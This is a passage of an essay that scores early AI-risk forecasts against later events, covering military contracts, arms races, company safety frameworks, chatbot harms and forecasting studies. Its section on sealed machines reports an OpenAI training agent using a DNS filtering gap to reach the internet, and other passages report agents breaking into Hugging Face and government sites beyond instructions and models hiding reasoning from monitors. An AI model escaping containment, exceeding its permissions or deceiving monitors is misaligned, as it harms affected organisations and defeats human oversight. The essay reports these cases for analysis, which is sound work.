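OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract itself permits use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

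That condition matters because Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that a person approve each attack. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen it. The models also run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, and OpenAI controls the safety systems around them and keeps security-cleared staff involved. On 2 March it added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

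The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits would hold. Outsiders can't inspect classified work, so they have to rely on the word of the two parties. OpenAI told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

### Seizure, secrecy and a Manhattan Project

Hibbard also warned in 2003 that governments might seize a breakthrough and forbid its discoverers to publish. He wrote that this had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s, but the precedent is weaker than he suggested. The US government put secrecy orders on some cryptographic inventions, but it withdrew the most controversial one within months, and academics published the most important idea of the decade, public-key cryptography, in 1976. British intelligence had discovered the same idea earlier and kept it secret until 1997, which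 shows that governments can hide research much more easily when they already own it.

No government is known to have seized a leading AI project. The Pentagon came close when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but it then did nearly the opposite and expelled the company from its systems. It could do this because other companies would sell it similar models. A government would have a stronger motive for seizure if one company were far ahead, so the claim is *undecided*.

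Later writers were more confident that governments would nationalise AI research. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* lists only a few ways in which private research could avoid nationalisation, such as an unexpected takeoff. It also quotes Sam Altman's view that governments that got serious about superhuman AI were "likely to out-resource any private company". Private companies have so far spent far more on the most capable models than any government has.

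In Hibbard's more hopeful scenario, the United States would fund a project to build safe AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He called this "plausible" and compared the possible budget with the defence budget at the time, $0.4 trillion. No such project exists, though American officials have invoked the Manhattan Project for AI programmes with other aims. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. A year later, President Trump made the same comparison when he launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. As a forecast, the safe-AI project has *failed* so far, although Hibbard said only that it could happen.

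He was also asked what would happen if some countries regulated AI and others didn't. He admitted this was "a disturbing problem" but thought it would shrink, because "the non-democracies are gradually disappearing". That prediction has *failed*. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were the majority. China, one of those autocracies, is now the main rival to the United States in AI. Hibbard's fallback was that democracies were richer and might finish first. American companies are still ahead, but only by months.

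### Treaties on weapons

In 2006 Hibbard suggested regulating intelligent weapons through treaties like those on nuclear, chemical and biological arms. After 13 years of talks, the countries meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to work on rules for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control, and to do so within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the final text leaves the question open, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from a country that favoured new laws called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

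The talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Yudkowsky in 2006 dismissed this kind of unanimous strategy as impossible, and 13 years without a treaty is evidence for his view. But treaties on chemical and biological weapons also took decades, and countries that want a ban can sign one without the others, as they did with landmines in 1997. Hibbard's suggestion is *undecided*. Such a treaty would not cover the AI models that soldiers use to choose targets or plan raids unless it defined a weapon very broadly.

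National law leaves a similar gap. The EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin points out.

### Whether anyone could police a treaty on AI itself

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed the common argument that regulation would fail because countries would compete, as they had with nuclear weapons, and set out how AI differed. He and Armstrong concluded in a 2011 abstract that countries would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons but would find it harder to coordinate. Even the country that won a race could suffer from an accident. But a bomb needs rare materials and large, recognisable machinery, while they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers everywhere. A country that cheated might also become too powerful to punish.

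The part about computers now looks too pessimistic. The most capable models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. The United States has used this bottleneck since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its policy has been inconsistent. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one of Nvidia's weaker chips to China, then allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful one. Amodei, whose company had lobbied for strong controls, wanted democracies to keep their lead.

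Controls on chips don't stop a country from learning from finished models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though it can break a company's terms of use. Adversaries can also use American models directly. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* describes Anthropic's finding that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

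Shulman and Armstrong's forecast is *mixed*. They were right that countries would find it hard to agree to controls and that commercial benefits would be an obstacle. But governments can count chips, as they can uranium, so a treaty would be easier to check than Shulman and Armstrong expected, at least while dangerous systems need a lot of hardware.

### The charge that nobody foresaw Hegseth

A few days after the Pentagon's ultimatum, the writer Casey Mock argued that the people who warned of AI doom had helped to bring it about. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reproduces much of the essay. Mock compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who is driven past a McDonald's after watching its commercials all day. He argued that officials wanted AI because they had heard for years that whoever controlled it would control the future. Mock also thought that the rationalists,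 the movement around Yudkowsky, "cannot model the messy Pete Hegseths of the world". In his view, they assumed that powerful people would pursue their interests sensibly, and made no allowance for bad faith, whims and petty rivalries.

Marcus agreed in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* and went further, writing that exaggerated warnings had made governments covet AI so much that they took it by force, and had led armies to use unreliable systems in war. In a similar essay he drafted in the summer of 2025, he listed the many things that language models still did badly and saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists. AI has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, so officials who expected it to matter were not simply misled by hype. His point about reliability is stronger, and Anthropic itself made the same point about autonomous weapons.

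Some early writers did consider the danger of bad rulers. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong, one of them from the Institute, wrote that in an arms race the powers with the most optimistic estimates of risk or the most "cavalier attitudes" towards it would be more likely to take the lead. They also named permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of one country's monopoly. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned that AGI could help a group plan a political takeover. Hibbard had made the political danger his main subject. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he worried less that an AI would fail to learn human values than that it would learn those of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominate everyone else for their benefit. He also predicted something close to the surveillance Anthropic refused to allow. He expected militaries to seek an advantage by collecting information about the battlefield,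 which he thought increasingly included civil society.

Muehlhauser even raised the danger that Mock describes. One of his ideas for slowing AI down was to get governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but he warned that if they took it that seriously, they might start an arms race.

Mock's criticism of how these writers imagined officials is stronger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team calculates how much safety to give up in order to win, and the danger can grow when more teams join or when the teams dislike each other more. The model accounts for enmity but leaves out impulsive decisions. Nobody predicted in these texts that a government would threaten, in the same week, to ban a company's product as a security risk and to commandeer it as essential.

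### A race between states

Shulman and Armstrong's most serious forecast was that, in a race to superintelligence, a state might start an AI Manhattan Project to get sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years. It could then use that AI to speed up its research. Rivals only months behind could end up many generations behind in technology, and the leader might be able to disarm even those with nuclear weapons.

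Shulman and Armstrong's argument is *undecided*. The United States and China are competing over AI, but companies do most of the work, and neither country has turned a lead into a capability that would cancel the other's nuclear deterrent. Specialists still disagree about what to fear. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) collects papers on whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI, and on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction. The argument will get its first real test if one country's AI starts to make years of military progress in a few months.

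## Claims about companies compared with how AI was built

Companies do most AI development, and early writers disagreed about who would be in charge of them. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the brightest researchers to lead the most advanced projects and make them safe. Hibbard answered in 2003 that researchers wouldn't make the decisions. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", rather than the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks, and those organisations to choose what the AIs valued.

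### The five-billion-dollar computer

Hibbard's figure, roughly $9 billion in today's money, was too low. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Colossus 2, the largest now operating, is close to one gigawatt.

Few organisations can pay for this, and even the leaders can't cover it from sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Hibbard's claim about who would own the most powerful AIs is *borne out*.

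He also expected individuals to have the breakthrough ideas and wealthy organisations to acquire them by hiring the researchers or buying the work. This is *borne out* too. Geoffrey Hinton and the two students who built AlexNet with him auctioned their tiny company to Google in 2012. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Microsoft began funding OpenAI in 2019.

Yudkowsky instead thought that building an AI required intelligence far above human ability in 2001, but that the requirement would fall as computers improved, so the cleverest project would be the first able to build one. Money mattered much less in this view, as it did in his later scenario of a small team with a few deep insights.

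But the same pages of *Creating Friendly AI* contain a qualification that has held up better than the forecast. If differences in funding mattered more than differences in intelligence, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. With enormous computing power, methods such as directed evolution might also work as well as careful design. Making the AI friendly could then take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that "cheated" by skipping it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. Modern training does rely heavily on trial and error and vast amounts of hardware, but nobody yet has a workable theory of Friendliness.

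### Who has the last word

Researchers do write much of what AI companies want their models to value. The philosopher Amanda Askell is the lead author of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. No leading company is known to have told its models to value profit. Commercial aims can still influence models through training, as they did when OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval.

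Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The company's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. Many of these employees stood to gain from a planned share sale, but they also included most of the company's researchers. The episode fits neither Yudkowsky's hope that brilliant researchers would push for caution nor a simple story of careful researchers and greedy executives.

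Another case fits Hibbard's account better. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team to study how to control superintelligence. Both team leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

Yudkowsky's claim is *mixed*. The leading projects attracted many of the best researchers, some of whom saw the dangers early, but this hasn't given them a solution or the power to impose one. Hibbard's claim about values is also *mixed*. He correctly predicted who would make the final decisions, but his prediction that companies would build AIs to value profit itself has been wrong so far.

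### Chatbots and their users

Hibbard wrote in the same message that the dangerous AIs would be those capable of "developing close personal relations with huge numbers of people". At the time, Yudkowsky was worried about nanotechnology and self-improving code, and few people besides Hibbard were worried about AIs forming relationships with people.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was at least 1.2 million people.

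Character.AI made such relationships its product. Its users talked, often for hours, with invented characters that remembered them and answered with affection. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of these conversations. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, but its legal position was already poor. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026) reports that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

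The assets included users' conversations. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), the attorneys general objected to selling them. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. User data will go with the platform, except for data from users under 18, according to the company's announcement.

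Hibbard's forecast of close relationships on a huge scale is *borne out*, and some of them have been dangerous. He was less accurate about who would run the dangerous ones. Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI, had helped invent the transformer at Google. He left after Google, partly because of safety concerns, declined to release a chatbot he had worked on. In this case the wealthy organisation was more cautious than the brilliant researcher, although in 2024 Google paid to license Character.AI's technology and rehired Shazeer. Hibbard was thinking mainly of the political power that such relationships could give an AI's owners, and that part of his forecast is *undecided*.

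### Whether customers would keep AI safe

People who doubted the danger often expected the market to prevent it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that technology was most likely to reflect human values in an open market where customers had to accept each small step.

Market pressure sometimes corrects a bad product. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering within days of users' complaints. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Both decisions followed what customers wanted. Character.AI isn't an example of the market correcting a product either, because much of the damage to the company came from lawsuits, and many people still wanted the product.

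Customers also have little reason to punish a company for harming somebody else. Hugging Face wasn't using OpenAI's product when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Kurzweil's claim is *mixed*, since markets correct faults that customers notice and dislike, but the faults the early advocates feared most would harm everyone.

### The machine without an internet connection

Sceptics often asked why anyone would connect a dangerous AI to the outside world. Yudkowsky heard this so often that in 2002 he staged a test. He played an AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who only had to refuse for two hours to keep him locked in. The first two volunteers let him out. He never published the conversations, so nobody can judge how much the result depended on the volunteers.

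The argument was about whether a sealed AI would stay sealed, and most people on both sides wrongly assumed that builders would start by sealing it. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft and OpenAI were connecting chatbots to the web, and developers now sell agents built to act online.

Developers did try to isolate some models during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups, which turn a website's name into a numerical address. The agent used the gap to reach the real internet and contact a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't do this and that monitoring would detect any successful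 attempt. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the gap to a configuration error.

OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training.

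OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets separate rules for research, staff use and public release. The research rules come closest to what the sceptics had imagined. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains that monitoring will automatically stop a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The policy came almost four years after ChatGPT, and the finished models still go online.

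Yudkowsky's warning that an AI might get out of its box is *borne out*, though this AI got out through a badly configured filter and didn't have to persuade anyone. He deserves limited credit because in 2001 he listed the idea that nobody could forcibly constrain an AI as a "conservative" design assumption, not a prediction.

### Promises to stop

In 2001 Yudkowsky favored informal pressure on AI projects over laws. He thought a list of design features, test problems and performance measures could help outsiders judge whether a project was making its AI friendly, though he didn't want anyone to rely on the list alone. The safety frameworks that companies began to publish in 2023 are much like such a list. They name dangerous capabilities, describe tests for them and say what the company will do if a model has them. One feature they share, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI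 Safety Policies*, is a commitment to halt development if such a capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

Companies have loosened some of these commitments because of their rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It argued that stopping would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

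Law has had the opposite effect. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet California's law and the European code for general-purpose models. It overlaps with the older one, which OpenAI still uses to define its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go further than the law requires. The new document gives some support to Hibbard's case for regulation.

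OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that concern about safety can still change what a company does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as at release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company moved resources towards safety.

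The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The pause followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had also gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI notified the agencies and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

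Two days after Condon's report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't yet make these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

An 11-day pause is short, though, and by December OpenAI was selling its GPT-6.2 Astra model. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that its pause hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI wants all the leading developers to accept the same limits.

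That worry has a clear precedent. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. Google also had chatbots it had not released. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by the following March Anthropic and Google had both released theirs. Their caution delayed their products by some months and ended once a competitor showed how many people wanted a chatbot.

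Hibbard expected elected governments to restrain companies in this position. Condon reports that by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, and President Trump had answered that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Asking for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, but the executives were asking for what Hibbard thought governments would have to force on them.

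Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees no longer believed that their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Researchers who knew the possible consequences of releasing the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

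These sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The companies also dispute that they would release such models carelessly. OpenAI said its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Still, Mills describes the division Hibbard predicted, between researchers who see a danger and an organisation that decides what to do about it.

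### The companies the advocates helped to start

Some early advocates helped found and fund DeepMind. Its founders included Shane Legg, who had won a prize from the Institute's Canadian branch and in 2011 called AI his "number one risk for this century". In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, one of the Institute's main donors, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first large investors. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also donated to the Institute, invested too.

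OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind. Elon Musk had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and was alarmed that Google owned the leading AI laboratory. In May 2015 Altman wrote to him that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway, so it would be better if somebody other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December. In 2017 it received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation then led by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky, who had criticised the Institute in 2012, joined OpenAI's board.

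Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Tallinn led the company's first big investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

Altman has credited the early advocates with more influence on AI's development than they would like. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoys provoking Yudkowsky, so "more than anyone else" needn't be taken literally, but the introductions and investments did happen.

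There is also a good case that AI would have arrived without them. Hinton's group had no connection with the Institute when it started the deep learning boom. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and Nvidia had developed its chips for video games. When Hinton auctioned his company, the bidders included Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu as well as DeepMind. The advocates' funding was also small compared with what came later. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 3% of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI.

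Their effect on timing is harder to dismiss. Google already had the technology for a chatbot like ChatGPT but was in no hurry to release one. OpenAI pushed Google to release one, and OpenAI existed largely because its founders were afraid of leaving AI to Google. Without OpenAI, another company would probably have released a popular chatbot, but perhaps a year or more later, and the cautious companies might have used the extra time.

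### Marcus's charge

Marcus accuses a wider group, everyone who loudly warned that AGI was near. He argues that they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and made them enormously rich on an unfulfilled promise. In his view, the warnings also drowned out calmer forecasts and drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography. He thinks the world might have had more time to prepare without the warnings.

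Some of the evidence supports him, because warnings and investment have often come from the same people. In March 2023, for example, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that same month he set up the company that became xAI. Marcus also signed the letter.

But the Institute had been warning about AI for more than a decade before much money went into the field, and the money came when neural networks started to work. ChatGPT then gained 100 million users in about two months, which attracted investors far more than a warning could. OpenAI's customers are also paying for a product it has delivered, even though it has not delivered AGI.

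Marcus charges both that the warnings exaggerated what AI could soon do and that they brought dangerous AI closer. AI's results in mathematics have since badly weakened the first complaint. The second would still hold if every warning was accurate, and it would then be much more serious, because the people who best understood the danger would have helped to create it.

### Credit for foreseeing a race

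Several advocates described a race to build AI before there was one. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 about the project that "cheated", and Shulman and Armstrong wrote in 2011 about competition between states. The forecast is *borne out*, but it is weaker evidence of good judgement than a forecast of something the advocates couldn't affect, because people in their circle funded, advised or inspired three of the leading competitors.

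Meta, Google's original AI group and the Chinese developers did not need the Institute to make them compete, so a race would probably have happened anyway, though it would have started differently and involved some different companies. The advocates' influence helps explain why the leading companies have frameworks and safety teams at all, and why OpenAI and Anthropic made the models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

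The advocates were worse at predicting their own effect. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the best way to influence technology was nearly always to "pick the technology you like, then try to accelerate it". The plan was for the Institute to build a Friendly AI and persuade other projects to follow its approach. He considered the risk that warnings would make the public hostile to AI, but not the risk that people who believed the warnings would each decide that the safest course was to build it first. Anyone who accepted his reasoning in 2001 would have expected careful projects to compete with careless ones, and would not have expected so many of the competitors to start out worried about AI's risks.

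## What studies of forecasting accuracy show

Scoring claims one at a time tends to favour memorable ones. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by collecting large numbers of forecasts, or by asking many people the same questions and waiting to see what happens.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Two Singularity Institute researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year the forecaster gave a 50% chance if there was one.

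The predicted dates for AI's arrival often differed by fifty years or more. Over a third fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A cynical explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a researcher's work look relevant, and the researcher will have retired before the prediction can be proved wrong. The data gave little support to another cynical theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

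Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predicted dates looked just like non-experts' came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their published data had no column identifying experts. They had apparently used a column for how each person reached a prediction, where "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. As a result, Kurzweil, Brooks, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The later paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the faulty comparison, so its statement that expert and non-expert dates were about equally scattered shouldn't count as evidence either.

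Armstrong also sorted the predictions by occupation. Of the predictions by people working on AGI, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group put it more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of those by AGI researchers. He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups seem to differ, and the early advocates belonged to the two most optimistic ones.

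That optimism looked like a bias in 2012. It looks less like one now, because a 2005 forecast of "10 to 25 years" meant 2015 to 2030, and that period isn't over. The same forecast made in 1965 was wrong. People have predicted AI in twenty years so often that there is good reason to distrust the number, but this doesn't show that any particular forecast is false.

### How optimistic the first AI researchers were

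Critics in the 2000s often pointed to AI's history of broken promises. Muehlhauser (2016) checked that history by reading several accounts of the field and tracking down the original predictions. He had run the Singularity Institute and was working for Open Philanthropy, so he had some reason to want the promises to look less foolish. He concluded that the early optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it.

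Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, though in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He is also often quoted as saying in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it, and the *Life* magazine article that quoted him also called Alan Turing "Ronald".

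I. J. Good's predicted dates were no more accurate than Yudkowsky's later ones. In 1962 Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a fairer picture than the famous quotations. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. No such machine existed when the 50 years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right, though nearly six in ten respondents had been too optimistic.

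Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow commercial task. This weakens the critics' argument, which often assumed that AI researchers had been promising human-level machines every decade. Most of the broken promises came from one generation, and later researchers had learned from them.

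Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the forecasts in the dataset came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasters who read and talk to one another may agree on twenty years without each having a separate reason for it.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong and Sotala returned to the subject in 2014 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, classifying predictions by what they claimed and how their authors had reached them. A prediction might give a date or outcome, say what would follow if something else happened, propose a plan, or raise a general issue about AI. Its author might have used a causal model, extended a trend without knowing its cause, compared AI with similar cases, argued philosophically, or relied on expert or non-expert judgement. They then applied this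 scheme to five well-known cases, including Searle's Chinese Room argument, Kurzweil's 1999 book and Omohundro's argument about AI drives.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College studying AI. They thought a carefully chosen group could make significant progress in a summer on getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Their forecast was very wrong, even though they knew as much about computers as anyone and had divided the problem into sensible parts.

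In 1965 Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy. He saw a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the current optimism would fade too. He was often right for the right reasons, for example about how badly computers would handle ambiguous language. But he had no background in computing, so anyone judging by credentials would have believed the Dartmouth group over him.

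Dreyfus predicted the twenty years after 1965 very well, but his views have held up poorly over the full sixty years since. He wrote that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could point to chess programs and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as evidence against this. The evidence is much stronger now that ordinary digital computers handle ambiguous language well.

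Armstrong and colleagues concluded that all the predictors were overconfident and that explicit models did better than intuition. For instance, Kurzweil's trends in computing held up better than his assessment of his own record. But five cases chosen for their fame can't establish how often experts fail, and the conclusion about models is based on very few of them.

They also thought the warnings about AI were more credible because critics kept proposing easy solutions and the advocates kept finding flaws in them. This shows that many critics hadn't thought hard about the problem, but it is weaker evidence for the warnings than it sounds, because a false theory can also survive many bad objections.

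Armstrong and colleagues drew a useful distinction between problems that need "grind" and problems that need "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a problem will take if it needs only more work and money, but not if it needs a new idea. The paper gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind. Yudkowsky expected AI to need insight, but it needed more grind than he thought, which helps explain why forecasters who extended trends in computing did better than he did.

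### The 2022 tournament

The nearest thing to a controlled test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with proven records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects.

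Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, and finally debated the other group in mixed teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that they typically spent dozens of hours on this. A 2022 forecast about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecaster for accuracy, so for distant questions FRI rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say.

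The two groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, who wrote up these results with FRI, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. A follow-up survey asked what the chance of extinction by 2100 would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' figure rose from 0.225% to 1% and the specialists' from 2% to 6%. Doubt about whether AGI was coming therefore explains only part of the gap. However, when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

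*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. Anyone who had read the mailing lists of the 2000s would have recognized those arguments. Participants who worried less said that AI would have no ill intent and that people would not give it control of critical systems. Those who worried more said that AI might act to prevent a shutdown and that people would hand over control for the sake of efficiency.

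Small differences between such low probabilities mean little. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) pointed to a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. People's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested that.

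The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more open to strange ideas.

### What happened to the near-term forecasts

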